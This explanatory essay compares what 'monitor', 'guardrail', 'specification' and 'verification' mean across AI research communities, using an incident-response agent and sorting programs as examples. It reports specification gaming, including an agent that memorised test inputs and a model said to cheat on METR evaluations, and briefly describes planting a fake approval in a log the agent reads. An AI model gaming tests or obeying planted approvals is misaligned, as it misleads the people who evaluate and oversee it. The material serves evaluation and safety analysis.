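# What "monitor", "guardrail", "specification" and "verification" mean in different AI research communities, and how to judge claims that use them

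## Four words in a safety claim and the communities that use them

A company might say that its AI agent "follows a specification, is monitored, sits behind guardrails and has been verified." These four terms come from research communities that developed largely separately, and each community uses them for its own mechanisms, with its own standard of evidence. A company could honestly make this claim because its engineers proved a theorem about a small program that controls every action the agent takes, or because the agent has a page of instructions, a log file, a profanity filter and a good score on a test set.

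An AI agent is a system that plans and carries out a multi-step task with little human supervision. Most agents are now built around a language model and act through tool calls. The model writes the name of an operation and its arguments, such as `restart(server="db-3")`, and ordinary software runs the operation and returns the result.

A company might use an agent to respond to incidents in its computer systems. When a server fails, the agent collects diagnostics, repairs the fault and sends a report to people outside the team. It works under two rules. It may change a system only after someone has approved changes for that incident, and it may not include secrets, such as passwords or access keys, in its reports.

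In *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, Ferrando (2026) built an agent of this kind with stricter rules. Before it repairs anything, the agent must have an approval no more than six monitoring steps old and a checkpoint, a saved copy of the system's state, no more than three steps old. In a separate experiment, he tested a rule requiring the approval to belong to the same incident, but that rule governed reports instead of repairs.

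### What each community accepts as evidence

Formal methods is the branch of computer science that treats programs as mathematical objects. Its researchers model a system and its surroundings, state a condition, and look for a proof that the system meets the condition in those surroundings. When the condition fails, their tools can often produce a counterexample, a concrete run that breaks it. For the incident-response agent, they might prove that the code that dispatches repairs never sends one out without a recorded approval. Such a proof covers every possible sequence of requests, provided that every repair goes through that code. Proving something about the language model itself is much harder. In *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda discussed by more than 100 participants, Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues (2025) judged that existing proof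 techniques could not give strong assurances about how the most advanced systems behave.

Security engineers ask who would gain from breaking a rule and what that person can access, and they trust a mechanism once competent people have tried and failed to defeat it. To test the same agent, they would hide the words "this change is approved" in a log file it will read, look for a route to the server that avoids the approval check, and try to alter the check itself. Ferrando shares the first of these concerns, and in his design the model's own statement that someone has approved an action does not count as evidence of approval. Security engineering's classic defence against the other two is the reference monitor, a component through which every access request must pass. The control catalogue of the US standards body NIST, as reproduced in CSF Tools' *AC-25*, requires a reference monitor to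 be tamperproof, always invoked and small enough for people to analyse and test it completely.

Machine-learning evaluators would measure how often the agent breaks the rules. They would run it on, say, 500 simulated incidents, count the unapproved repairs and leaked secrets, and report a rate. The rate applies to incidents that resemble the simulated ones, and even there it has a margin of error. If 500 independent runs contain no violations, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6 per cent (the usual 95 per cent upper limit, roughly 3 divided by the number of runs). The count also depends on the scoring method. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) compares a benchmark's own scoring, the judgments of language models and a very simple check on the record of a run, to see whether they agree and what each one misses. The simple check uses two bits, whether the agent should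 have written to the system and whether it did.

Interpretability researchers study a model's activations, the numbers that the layers of a neural network compute while it processes a text. Suppose that a certain pattern of activations appears whenever the agent has read a valid approval. The pattern may contribute to the agent's decision to repair something, or it may only accompany that decision. To find out, the researchers run causal experiments. They suppress the pattern and see whether the agent stops repairing things, then insert it where no approval exists and see whether the agent goes ahead. A good result helps explain why the agent obeys the rule, but it gives little evidence about how often the agent obeys it or what happens when someone attacks the software around the model.

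Many people work in more than one of these fields, so the boundaries between them are rough, but none of the four kinds of evidence can replace another. A proof about the dispatch code does not give an error rate for the secret filter, and a low error rate on ordinary incidents is weak evidence about how well a system will perform against an attacker who chooses the incidents.

### Traces, properties and checkers

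A trace is the ordered record of events in one run. Here are two short ones, with letters for incidents:

- diagnose A, approve A, repair A, report A
- diagnose B, approve A, repair B

Ferrando's traces are more detailed. Each event has an identifier, a source, a kind, a timestamp and some data, and the events appear in the order the monitoring software received them. The traces also include blocked attempts, such as a refused repair that changed no server, so anyone writing a rule about repairs has to decide whether it covers attempts or only completed changes.

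A property is a condition that each trace either meets or breaks. The approval rule is a property. The first trace above meets it, and the second breaks it because the approval was for the wrong incident. The rule about secrets is also a property if it is stated as "No report contains the text of a stored key", since one trace is enough to check it. The stronger rule "No report reveals anything about a stored key" can't be checked on a single trace. Checking it requires comparing runs that differ only in the key to see whether the reports differ too. Formal-methods researchers call such conditions hyperproperties.

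Properties divide into safety and liveness. Alpern and Schneider (1986), in *Recognizing Safety and Liveness*, informally describe a safety property as one that says some "bad thing" does not happen during a run. A liveness property says that some good thing eventually does. The approval rule is a safety property, because an unapproved repair breaks it at an identifiable moment and nothing later in the run can undo the violation. "The agent eventually resolves every incident" is a liveness property. No finite trace breaks it, because the resolution might still come later. Adding a thirty-minute deadline turns it into a safety property, because it is then broken as soon as an incident passes the deadline unresolved.

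Not everyone follows this usage. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, uses "safety property" for any formula in temporal logic (a notation for the order of events) about an agent's plan. That definition also includes the requirement that the agent eventually resolve the incident. In everyday talk about AI, safety means the absence of harm, so an agent that wipes the wrong database with a valid approval is unsafe even though it followed the approval rule.

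A tool that checks whether a trace or a program has a property can miss violations or raise false alarms. The teaching slides *Program Analysis* give the standard definitions for tools that look for bugs. A sound tool misses no bug of the kind it covers, so a user can trust it when it passes a program. A complete tool reports only real bugs, so a user can trust its alarms. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a checker that rejects every program is sound and one that accepts every program is complete. A speaker at SPLASH (2016), a programming conference, noted that "sound" typically has the opposite sense for tools that analyse a program while it runs, where it means that every warning is genuine. If a vendor advertises a sound monitor, it therefore helps to ask whether the guarantee covers its passes or its alarms.

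Trained detectors rarely come with either guarantee, and their makers quote error rates instead. Suppose the agent writes 1,000 reports, 10 of which contain a secret. A detector flags 9 of those 10, a true-positive rate of 90 per cent, and 20 of the 990 clean reports, a false-positive rate of about 2 per cent. Although both rates look good, 20 of the 29 flagged reports are false alarms.

The detector gives each report a score and flags those above a threshold that someone chooses. A lower threshold might catch the tenth secret but would probably stop more clean reports too. A single pair of rates therefore describes the detector at only one threshold.

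### The four words side by side

The table gives the usual sense of each word in each community. "Hardly used" means that researchers in that community have another term or rarely need one.

| | Formal methods | Security engineering | Machine-learning evaluation | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Specification** | A formula or state machine that sorts traces into allowed and forbidden | An access policy: who may do what to which resource | A prose document, a reward or a labelled test set | Hardly used |
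| **Monitor** | A program built from a written rule that reads a trace and returns a verdict | A reference monitor, which allows or refuses every access request | A trained model that scores text or actions against a threshold | A probe: a small classifier trained on activations |
| **Guardrail** | Hardly used; nearest term: runtime enforcement | Hardly used; nearest term: access control | A filter on inputs or outputs, or trained refusals | Hardly used; nearest term: steering, which changes activations during a run |
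| **Verification** | A proof that a model of the system satisfies a formula | Analysis and attack testing of the mechanism that enforces the policy | Test runs with a count of failures, or a model's judgment of each answer | Hardly used; nearest term: a causal test of a proposed mechanism |

Of the four words, "monitor" probably causes the most trouble in practice, because it sounds concrete. A security engineer who reads that an agent is monitored may assume that no action takes effect without permission. The evaluator who wrote the sentence may have meant that a classifier scores messages after the agent sends them. Tegmark and colleagues use the word about as broadly as anyone. Their monitors can be filters, event loggers or anomaly detectors, and can cover a system's inputs, outputs, written reasoning or internal activity. One of their examples is a classifier that filters a chatbot's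 replies before the user sees them, which many product teams would call a guardrail.

"Guardrail" has an even looser meaning. *The SMART+ Framework for AI Systems* (2025) defines guardrails as the "technical, procedural, and ethical boundaries" that keep an AI system within safe, lawful and intended limits. That definition covers both a program that blocks unapproved repairs and a rule in the staff handbook.

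Even in formal methods, the field with the strictest idea of verification, the term "runtime verification" can mislead outsiders. It means checking an execution against a specification, often while it is still running. This gives evidence about that run but, unlike a proof, does not cover runs that have not happened yet.

### Verification and validation in the Singapore Consensus

Tegmark and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to write one research agenda for all of these groups. They note that different authors define the terms in ways that are not equivalent, and they include a glossary that defines the terms for their own document only, without claiming that their definitions are better than anyone else's. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) keeps the same wording for the terms that matter here.

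The glossary defines a specification as a "specific definition of desired system behaviour". Verification means giving justifications or guarantees, qualitative or quantitative, that a system meets its specification. Validation means ensuring that the specification and the finished system meet the needs of the user, the developer or society. The glossary summarises verification as "did I build the system right?" and validation as "did I build the right system?" Assurance is the broader process of determining whether a system performs as intended, and requires both verification and validation.

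These definitions come from systems engineering, the discipline that manages large projects from requirements to operation. Systems engineers need a word for the step of comparing a product with its requirements, whatever the method, so the Singapore definition of verification is very wide. The chapter on verification covers attack testing, mathematical proof, interpretability and experiments that test whether a safety method can find a flaw deliberately built into a model. It treats formal verification as a special case that gives a 100 per cent guarantee under stated assumptions. A developer who follows the glossary may write "verified" after using any of these methods, or on the basis of a qualitative argument, but a formal-methods researcher will take the word to mean that there is a proof.

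Tegmark and colleagues point out that people also differ on what counts as the system, with some including only the language model and others adding its filters and supporting software. A developer who has verified the incident-response agent's approval check has verified one component. That supports the claim "the agent has been verified" only if the agent has no other way to change a server.

Validation is easy to skip because verification can succeed without it. Suppose engineers prove that the incident-response agent never changes a system without an approval for that incident. An incident then stays open for three weeks, and the agent repairs a server using an approval from the first day, when the fault looked quite different. The proof still holds, since the agent met its specification. Even Ferrando's stricter rule might have allowed the repair. Its six-step window counts attempted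 and completed tool calls, not days, so a three-week-old approval can still pass if the agent has done little since. A limit in days would need a monitor that reads timestamps. Whether to count steps or days, and how many to allow, depends on what the people who run the servers need, which a proof about the agent cannot establish. Ferrando says that he chose his numbers to illustrate the method, and that anyone who deploys such a system must derive suitable limits from their own requirements.

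Practitioners do not always distinguish verification from validation. *The SMART+ Framework for AI Systems* describes a step in which an organisation validates that its guardrails perform as intended, under normal and stressful conditions, and then records the results in "guardrail verification reports". In the Singapore vocabulary, that step is verification if the testers compared the guardrail with a written requirement, and validation if they asked whether the requirement was the right one. Readers can't tell which they did from the report's title, so they have to find out what the testers compared the guardrail with.

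## Finding out what the specification is

When a company writes that its agent "follows a specification", the specification could be a logical formula, an access policy, a prose document, a reward used in training or a set of tests. The same rule can be expressed in all five forms, and whether a particular run broke it can depend on the form.

The approval rule for the incident-response agent is "no remediation without approval for that incident", where remediation means any repair that changes a system. Suppose the engineers who wrote the rule never considered that someone might withdraw an approval. A manager approves changes for incident A, reads the diagnostics and withdraws the approval. Ten minutes later, the agent tries to restart the server.

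### The approval rule in five forms

As a logical formula, the rule is a statement about every event in a trace:

∀t ∀i ( Repair(t, i) → ∃s ( s < t ∧ Approve(s, i) ) )

The rule can be written as a formula: for every time t and every incident i, if the agent makes a repair for i at time t, then someone approved changes for i at an earlier time s. Programmers can attach a similar rule to the function that performs repairs, using a precondition, which must hold when the function starts ("the record contains an approval for this incident"), and a postcondition, which the function guarantees when it finishes ("the server has restarted and the log shows the incident number"). A program can decide whether a trace satisfies the formula, and two competent people checking by hand will reach the same answer. If the approval for incident A is withdrawn and the agent then restarts the server anyway,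 they will all find that the agent kept the rule, because an approval for A came before the repair and the formula has no symbol for a withdrawal.

An access policy might read: "The agent may run `restart` or `patch` for an incident if the approval register lists that incident. Refuse every other request." The software that enforces the policy checks each request before any server changes. If the manager withdraws an approval, whether the agent can still restart the server depends on how the register records the withdrawal. If the register deletes the entry, the software refuses the restart. If it adds a second entry marked "withdrawn" and the policy only requires an approval, the software allows the restart. Because the policy's last sentence covers operations that nobody listed, the agent can't use a new tool until someone permits it. Security engineers call this default deny.

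In prose, the rule could be an instruction to the model: "Before you change any system, check that someone has approved changes for the incident you are working on. If you are not sure, ask." The model interprets this during the run, and afterwards a person or another model may read the trace and judge whether it complied. Most people would take the instruction to exclude withdrawn approvals, and a capable model would probably interpret it the same way. A prose rule can therefore cover cases its author missed, but nobody can be certain in advance how the model will interpret it.

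A reward is a number that a training algorithm tries to increase. The engineers might give the agent 10 points for each resolved incident and subtract 5 for each repair without approval. Scoring code or a trained model checks whether the agent broke the rule, usually only during training. If the code looks for any earlier approval, the agent loses no points for making a repair after that approval was withdrawn. The points for resolving an incident can also outweigh the penalty. An agent that repairs a server without approval and resolves the incident earns 10 − 5 = 5 points, while one that waits for an approval that never comes earns 0, so training with these numbers favours breaking the rule.

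A test set pairs each simulated incident with an expected outcome. In some incidents, the approval is missing or belongs to another incident, and the agent passes if it leaves the server alone. A script scores the agent using labels that people wrote. If no incident in the set includes a withdrawal of approval, the score doesn't depend on how the agent would respond to one.

### Prose specifications at OpenAI and Anthropic

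The Model Spec is OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes it as a "formal framework for model behavior". "Formal" here means something like "official", since the document consists of principles and short example conversations written in English. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, the version of 29 October 2026 has five core values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

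Instructions to a model can conflict, so the Model Spec ranks them. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* give the order as root, system, developer, user and guideline. Root rules come from OpenAI, and nobody can override them in a conversation. A company that builds an incident-response agent would normally write its approval rule as a developer instruction, so a user who types "skip the approval this time" should not be able to override it.

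The approval itself is harder to place in this order because it will often reach the model as a tool's output, such as a reply from the ticket system. In October 2025, OpenAI clarified that models may sometimes treat relevant tool outputs as having implicit authority, if this fits the user's intent and avoids unintended side effects. But a false approval that an attacker plants in a log file also reaches the model as a tool output. Under the prose rule, the model has to tell the real approval from the false one, whereas the access policy checks the register and ignores the log.

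Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that the October 2026 version has clearer guidance on authorisation and new guidance on supporting human oversight and correction. In one example, described in Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, a model booking a business trip must stay within an agreed budget of 4,000 dollars and a 24-hour limit, even if exceeding them would serve the user's interests. In another, the model has standing permission to pay a supplier's recurring invoices under 5,000 dollars, but may still have to stop because of the bank details. This is similar to the withdrawn approval, because a permission that looks valid may no longer apply.

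When a situation arises that nobody foresaw, OpenAI wants the model to raise the issue and let the person decide. OpenAI warns against two alternatives, in a passage that the blogger thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. A model that follows instructions purely literally fails when people did not anticipate the situation, and a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants replaces that person's judgment with its own. thezvi objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little help with hard cases. This is a weakness in a document that relies on examples to settle grey areas.

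Anthropic's equivalent is the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. Anthropic wrote it mainly for Claude, whereas OpenAI writes the Model Spec mainly for people. Anthropic prefers good judgment to strict rules and includes only a short list of absolute prohibitions. Where the text needs interpretation, it wants Claude to choose the reading that makes the whole document most coherent. The decision in an unforeseen case therefore depends even more on the model. Dantas and colleagues identify a drawback of this approach when they discuss Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model on written principles. Two principles may conflict, and the model can neither prove nor disprove that it complies with any one of them.

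A published document also doesn't show that a model follows it. OpenAI usually writes the Model Spec to describe behaviour up to three months ahead, and says its production models do not yet fully match it. Training may lag behind the text or teach something that contradicts it. A model can give the right answers in training for unintended reasons, then behave differently in a new situation.

To measure the gap, OpenAI released Model Spec Evals, a set of test scenarios meant to cover as many of the Model Spec's statements as possible with a few examples each. This test set is in effect a second specification. A model can pass every scenario about side effects and still misapply the principle in a case the set leaves out.

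### "Specification" as a system's purpose

In AI safety, "specification" can also refer to something that nobody has written down. *Building safe artificial intelligence* (Ortega, Maini and colleagues at DeepMind, 2018) divides technical AI safety into specification, robustness and assurance. Specification here means defining a system's purpose so that it behaves as its operators truly want. Robustness is the ability to withstand disturbances such as unusual inputs and attacks. Assurance means monitoring and controlling the system while it operates.

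They distinguish between ideal, design and revealed specifications. The ideal specification describes a system that does exactly what its operators want, and is hard to put into words. For the incident-response agent, it might be that no server changes unless a responsible person who knows the current facts agrees. The design specification is what the engineers use to build the system, such as a reward. The revealed specification is the description that best fits what the system does. After studying the agent's traces, someone might conclude that it repairs a server whenever a manager has posted anything at all about the incident.

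Formal-methods researchers normally use "specification" only for the written statement against which they check a system. They would treat a badly chosen statement as a validation problem and a failure to meet it as a verification problem. Ortega and colleagues speak of a specification problem whenever the behaviour differs from the ideal, wherever the fault lies. The restart after the withdrawal is therefore a specification problem in the 2018 sense, even though the agent satisfied the formula. (Ways of telling such faults apart are the subject of the next section.)

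### From a sentence to a formula

Before a machine can check a prose rule, someone has to choose predicates, the basic conditions that are true or false of each event. For the predicate `Repair(t, i)`, the engineers must decide which tool calls make it true. Restarting a server clearly does, but deleting old files to free disk space might not, and a diagnostic that pauses a database for two seconds is debatable. The call `restart(server="db-3")` doesn't include an incident number, so no program can evaluate `Repair(t, i)` until the engineers add one to the call or record it somewhere else.

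*NeuroNL2LTL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) makes these definitions part of the input to an automatic translator. The translator turns requirements into linear temporal logic, which has operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". Along with each requirement, it receives a plain description of what every symbol stands for. It needs these descriptions to choose the right symbols for a requirement such as "the sensor must eventually calibrate after detecting an obstacle".

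The next step is to settle ambiguities. "Every repair needs an approval" has at least two readings:

- ∀r ( Repair(r) → ∃a ( Approval(a) ∧ Covers(a, r) ) )
- ∃a ( Approval(a) ∧ ∀r ( Repair(r) → Covers(a, r) ) )

The first formula requires each repair to be covered by some approval, while the second requires a single approval to cover all repairs. If a manager approves incidents A and B separately and the agent repairs both, the run satisfies the first formula but violates the second, so a monitor built from the second would raise a false alarm. Such ambiguous sentences are common. *FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) cites human audits of translation datasets in which up to 48 per cent of sentences had more than one legitimate reading.

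Finally, someone has to check that the formula means the same thing as the sentence. Simple automatic checks can miss differences in meaning. Quansah and Bonnah test whether at least one run could satisfy each formula and at least one could break it, which rules out formulas that are always false or always true. On requirements held back from training, 86 per cent of their system's formulas passed, but only 28 per cent were logically equivalent to the reference translation. "Every approval eventually leads to a repair" would pass both checks, even though it is not the rule the engineers wanted.

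The reward in that system also doesn't compare the formula's meaning with the requirement. It gives points for a formula that parses and passes the two checks, and subtracts points for corrections. Training on this reward still helped. When Quansah and Bonnah removed it, the share of equivalent translations fell by more than 30 per cent in relative terms.

Dantas and colleagues call this step the translation bottleneck. In the studies they reviewed, language models wrote temporal-logic formulas with valid syntax more than 90 per cent of the time. For accuracy of meaning, they cite Planetarium, a benchmark on which models translate descriptions of planning problems into PDDL, a language for automated planners. GPT-4o produced valid syntax in 96.1 per cent of cases but the correct meaning in 24.8 per cent. The best fine-tuned model got the meaning right in 34.2 per cent. If the formula is wrong,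 even a powerful checker can report "no violation found" for an unsafe plan.

These percentages are weak evidence about current systems. GPT-4o dates from 2024, the benchmark covers planning problems rather than safety rules, and several of the studies behind the syntax figure concern general translation without an agent. But the argument about wrong formulas doesn't depend on the exact numbers. Dantas and colleagues also found no study that reported a rate of errors in meaning below 10 per cent for open-ended tasks. Asking the user to clarify, or splitting a long requirement into parts, reduced the errors but didn't eliminate them.

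### How FOL-Proof checks a translation

Clark and Katz's FOL-Proof takes an English sentence and a language model's translation of it into first-order logic, the logic of "all", "some", "and" and "not". To check whether the two match, it parses the sentence with the English Resource Grammar, a large set of grammatical rules that linguists wrote by hand, instead of using another language model as a judge. It finds the readings that the grammar allows, and fixed rules turn each supported reading into a formula.

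A solver compares the model's formula φ with each reading ψ by searching for a situation in which one is true and the other false, which would satisfy ¬(φ ↔ ψ). If it proves that no such situation exists, the formulas are equivalent and FOL-Proof certifies the translation. If the search is complete and every supported reading differs from φ, FOL-Proof returns "not derivable". It abstains when the search is incomplete or the solver runs out of time, and it has a separate verdict for malformed formulas.

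Clark and Katz tested FOL-Proof on translations by three small language models. On their own benchmark of long sentences, only 692 of 3,000 translations matched the reference. FOL-Proof's verdict was right for 99.7 per cent of them all. Language models did much worse as judges. One model's approval was almost no evidence that a translation was correct, because it accepted 97.8 per cent of the correct translations but rejected only 4.8 per cent of the wrong ones.

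FOL-Proof's own mistakes on that benchmark were ten translations that it certified even though they disagreed with the reference. Five came from sentences of the form "Some A is not P", which it accepted as "No A is P". The grammar permits that reading, but people rarely intend it. Clark and Katz suggest that accuracy rises to 100 per cent if such cases count as real ambiguity. That seems too generous for safety rules, because an exemption such as "some server does not need approval" could become "no server needs approval" and still receive a certificate.

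The high accuracy also comes with limited coverage. On ProofWriter, an established set of reasoning problems, FOL-Proof abstained on about 22 per cent of the correct reference translations. When Clark and Katz let a reasoning program use only certified translations, every answer it gave was correct, but it answered only 25.5 per cent of the ProofWriter questions, because a single uncertified premise could prevent it from answering.

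FOL-Proof would need more work before it could check the approval rule. It has no operators for time, so it can't directly handle "before". It also doesn't match synonyms, so it wouldn't connect "remediation" in the sentence with `Repair` in the formula. Each new subject area needs its own conversion rules. Clark and Katz built theirs with a language model's help and tested them partly on benchmark cases, so the accuracy may be lower on a company's incident procedures. A grammar also can't determine whether deleting old files counts as a repair.

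### Questions to ask about any specification

- **Where is the text?** Ask for the version as well. OpenAI revised the Model Spec five times between September 2025 and October 2026, so a model's training, its test scores and the page that a customer reads may rest on different versions. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) also warns that the public text may not include every detail. For a reward, the text is the scoring code or the instructions to the people who rate answers.
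- **Who interprets it?** If a model does, ask whether it is the same model that the specification is supposed to constrain, and whether anyone reviews its decisions.
- **Can a machine check it?** For a formula or an access policy, the answer depends on whether the system records the facts that the rule mentions, such as the incident number. For prose, a machine can only offer another model's judgment, which has an error rate of its own.
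- **What does it leave open?** Pick a case that the author probably missed, such as the withdrawn approval, and ask what the system would do. Then ask which line of the text or code produces that answer.

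## Telling apart a missing requirement, an underspecified model and a gamed objective

The approval formula let the agent restart a server after a manager had withdrawn approval, because nobody had written down the requirement that withdrawn approval no longer counts. Some people would call this underspecification, and others would say the agent gamed its specification. Researchers also use those terms for different faults, and repairing one fault usually leaves the others in place. The simple task of sorting a list of numbers into ascending order can show all of these faults.

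### An empty list that meets the specification

An engineer specifies a sorting program by requiring that no number in the output is larger than the next one. For an output y with n numbers:

∀i ( 1 ≤ i < n → yᵢ ≤ yᵢ₊₁ )

A program that ignores its input and always returns an empty list meets this specification, since an empty list has no numbers out of order. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes a real case. GenProg is a tool that repairs faulty programs by evolving variants and favouring those that pass more tests. MIT Lincoln Labs tried it on a faulty sorting program, with tests that checked only whether the output was in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list every time.

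A formal specification S determines a set of programs, namely those that satisfy it on every allowed input x:

Sat(S) = { p : S(x, p(x)) holds for every allowed x }

A specification S is incomplete if a program that nobody wants can satisfy it. A proof shows only that a program satisfies S, so someone could correctly prove that a program that always returns an empty list meets the ordering requirement.

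The engineer left out the requirement that the output contain the same numbers as the input. *Certification of Bilateral Patience Sort in Theorema and Rocq* (2026), a machine-checked proof about a sorting algorithm, requires the output to be both sorted and a permutation of the input, which means each number must appear as many times in the output as in the input. If the engineer only required the same numbers to occur in both lists, a program could turn [3, 1, 3] into [1, 3] and still meet the specification.

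*DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) counts the outputs that a specification permits for each input, to find such gaps automatically. In the paper's terms, a specification is strong if it permits exactly one output for every allowed input, and weak if it permits more than one for some input. For the input [3, 1, 2], the ordering requirement alone permits [1, 2, 3], [7, 7], the empty list and infinitely many others. Adding the permutation requirement leaves only [1, 2, 3].

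Their tool works on Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. It makes small changes to a program, keeps the changed versions that still verify, and searches for an input on which one of them gives a different output from the original. One program in their data calculates how many rungs someone must add to a ladder so that no step is too high. Its specification required only that the output be zero or more, so a version that always returns 0 also verified. For a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original returned 462.

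The ladder specification came from VeriEquivBench, a collection for which a language model wrote two specifications per problem, one labelled strong and one labelled weak. Among files containing a single program, 70.2 per cent of the specifications labelled strong were weak. Permitting several outputs may have been correct for some of those problems, but the ladder problem has only one correct answer.

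A strong specification can still be wrong. "The output is a permutation of the input in descending order" permits exactly one output for each input, but that output is wrong when the list should be ascending. Sometimes people want a weak specification. The approval rule, for example, rightly leaves the incident-response agent free to choose its repair. But an agent that never repairs anything also satisfies the rule, just as the empty list satisfies the ordering requirement. If the company wants its incidents resolved, it has to require that separately.

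Engineers can routinely test a specification by introducing deliberate faults and checking whether the specification catches them. In *MutDafny*, Amaral and Mendes (2025) ran their tool on 794 Dafny programs and identified five weak specifications after examining some of the undetected faults by hand. The method finds only the gaps that its faults expose. *POSTCONDBENCH* (2026) compares two ways of generating faults. In some settings, about a fifth of the specifications that looked complete under one method failed to catch faults generated by the other.

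The same check applies if the specification is a test suite. In *TestSuiteBench*, Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to write tests from detailed specifications, then planted faults that each broke a single requirement. Even the best agents' tests caught fewer than 60 per cent of the faults.

### Two sorters that tie on the test

Suppose a company now trains two neural networks to sort lists of numbers. They have the same design, training data and code, and differ only in the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during training. The training lists contain at most 10 numbers, and all the target answers are correct. On new lists of up to 10 numbers, both networks get 99.8 per cent right. On lists of 50 numbers, one gets 95 per cent right and the other 12 per cent.

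The requirement is complete here, and neither network has exploited anything. The short lists simply don't contain enough information to choose between them. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this underspecification. If R(f) is the expected error of a model f on data like its training data, and ε is a difference small enough to count as a tie, the tied models are:

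F* = { f : R(f) ≤ R_min + ε }

Here R_min is the lowest error that any available model achieves. A training process is underspecified if it could return many of the models in F*. This is a problem when the models behave differently in use, because the usual test can't show which one the process has returned.

D'Amour and colleagues illustrate the problem with a simple epidemic model. Early infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the average infectious period. The pairs β = 0.3, D = 10 days and β = 0.45, D = 4 days both give a daily growth rate of 0.2, so they fit the early data equally well. But with the first pair the model predicts that about 30 per cent of the population will be infected at the peak, and with the second about 12 per cent. To choose between the pairs, the forecaster needs another kind of data, such as how long patients remain infectious,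 because measuring the early growth rate more precisely would not help.

In their vision experiment, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the photograph collection ImageNet, changing only the random seed. Average accuracy on ordinary test photographs was 75.9 per cent, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, average accuracy fell to 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its accuracy on pixelated ones.

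The evidence of underspecification is the wider spread between copies that had looked interchangeable. The large fall in the average is not evidence of it, since the fall affected the copies in general and might come from something the training data lacks.

The medical experiment used 10 models that detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. They differed only in the random starting point of their final training stage. Their accuracy varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from training than on the standard test set (z = 2.47, one-sided p = 0.007). The statistical test accounted for the smaller size of the new-camera set, which had 287 images against 3,712 in the standard set. Two of the models also assigned similar probabilities of disease to images from the familiar cameras but markedly different ones to images from the new camera.

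These models are old and small by current standards, and the experiments don't show how large the effect is in today's agents. Later work has built on the paper, whose journal version appeared in 2022. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) defines the smallest stress test that can decide between two models that fit the data equally well. It also cites a 2022 finding by Jiang and colleagues that disagreement between training runs predicts test error. Such disagreement could be a warning sign that is easy to check, because comparing two models' answers doesn't require knowing the right ones. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) uses a model of prostate-cancer risk to study how underspecification relates to the harm done when a model violates requirements that doctors would expect it to meet.

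Formal-methods researchers sometimes use the same word for the empty-list problem. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026), for example, uses "underspecification issues" to describe programs whose written conditions are too weak. The remedy there is to write another requirement. In D'Amour and colleagues' sense, the written requirement may be perfect, and the remedy is more informative data or a constraint on training.

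### A program that recognises the test

Another program stores the 20 published test lists with their correct answers. It returns the stored answer if its input is one of those lists and otherwise returns the input unchanged, so it scores 100 per cent on the test even though it can't sort.

This behaviour is usually called specification gaming, a name that comes from DeepMind. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define it as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In one of their examples, a simulated robot was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one. It was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face, so it turned the block upside down instead of stacking it. They attribute such behaviour to a badly specified task and expect it to become more of a problem as learning algorithms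 improve, since a better algorithm may find a loophole that a weaker one misses.

The definition doesn't require a motive, so a lookup table can game a test. Whether a behavior counts as gaming depends on what the designer intended. Krakovna and colleagues admit that they have no objective way to distinguish gaming from welcome ingenuity, such as the surprising move that helped the program AlphaGo beat a Go champion.

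One way to measure gaming is to subtract the intended score from the proxy score, the one that the system can raise directly:

gap(p) = proxy(p) − intended(p)

Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) could calculate both scores in *AI Safety Gridworlds* because they built small artificial worlds. Each world had a visible reward and a performance function, hidden from the agent, that measured the behaviour they wanted. Outside such worlds, evaluators usually have to estimate the intended score from tests that the system hasn't seen.

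*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) did this for 30 programming tasks, ranging from a small file parser to an operating-system kernel. The coding agents could see tests of individual features, but the tests that combined those features were hidden. All the agents came close to full marks on the visible tests, but many did much worse on the hidden ones. One produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs.

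Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap as a measure of gaming, which seems too broad. An agent that builds each feature honestly but fails to make the features work together also has a gap. Weaker models had larger gaps on average, which lack of skill would explain at least as well as gaming. The two learned sorters would have different gaps on a hidden test of long lists, although neither recognised the visible test.

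*TestJack* (2026), a method for auditing coding benchmarks, compares the constants in a program with the values in its tests and sends any matches to a reviewer. A shared 40-digit checksum suggests that the program contains a hard-coded answer, but a match can also be harmless, such as a shared 0. *TestJack* also changes the suspicious inputs slightly. If the lookup program gets [3, 1, 2] right and [4, 1, 2] wrong, it probably isn't sorting its inputs. *TestJack* treats incriminating remarks in an agent's transcript only as supporting evidence.

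### GPT-5.6 Sol and the claim "passed the evaluation"

In June 2026, METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different results because of gaming (METR, 2026). Its main measure is the 50 per cent time horizon, which is how long a task takes a person when the model completes tasks of that length half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

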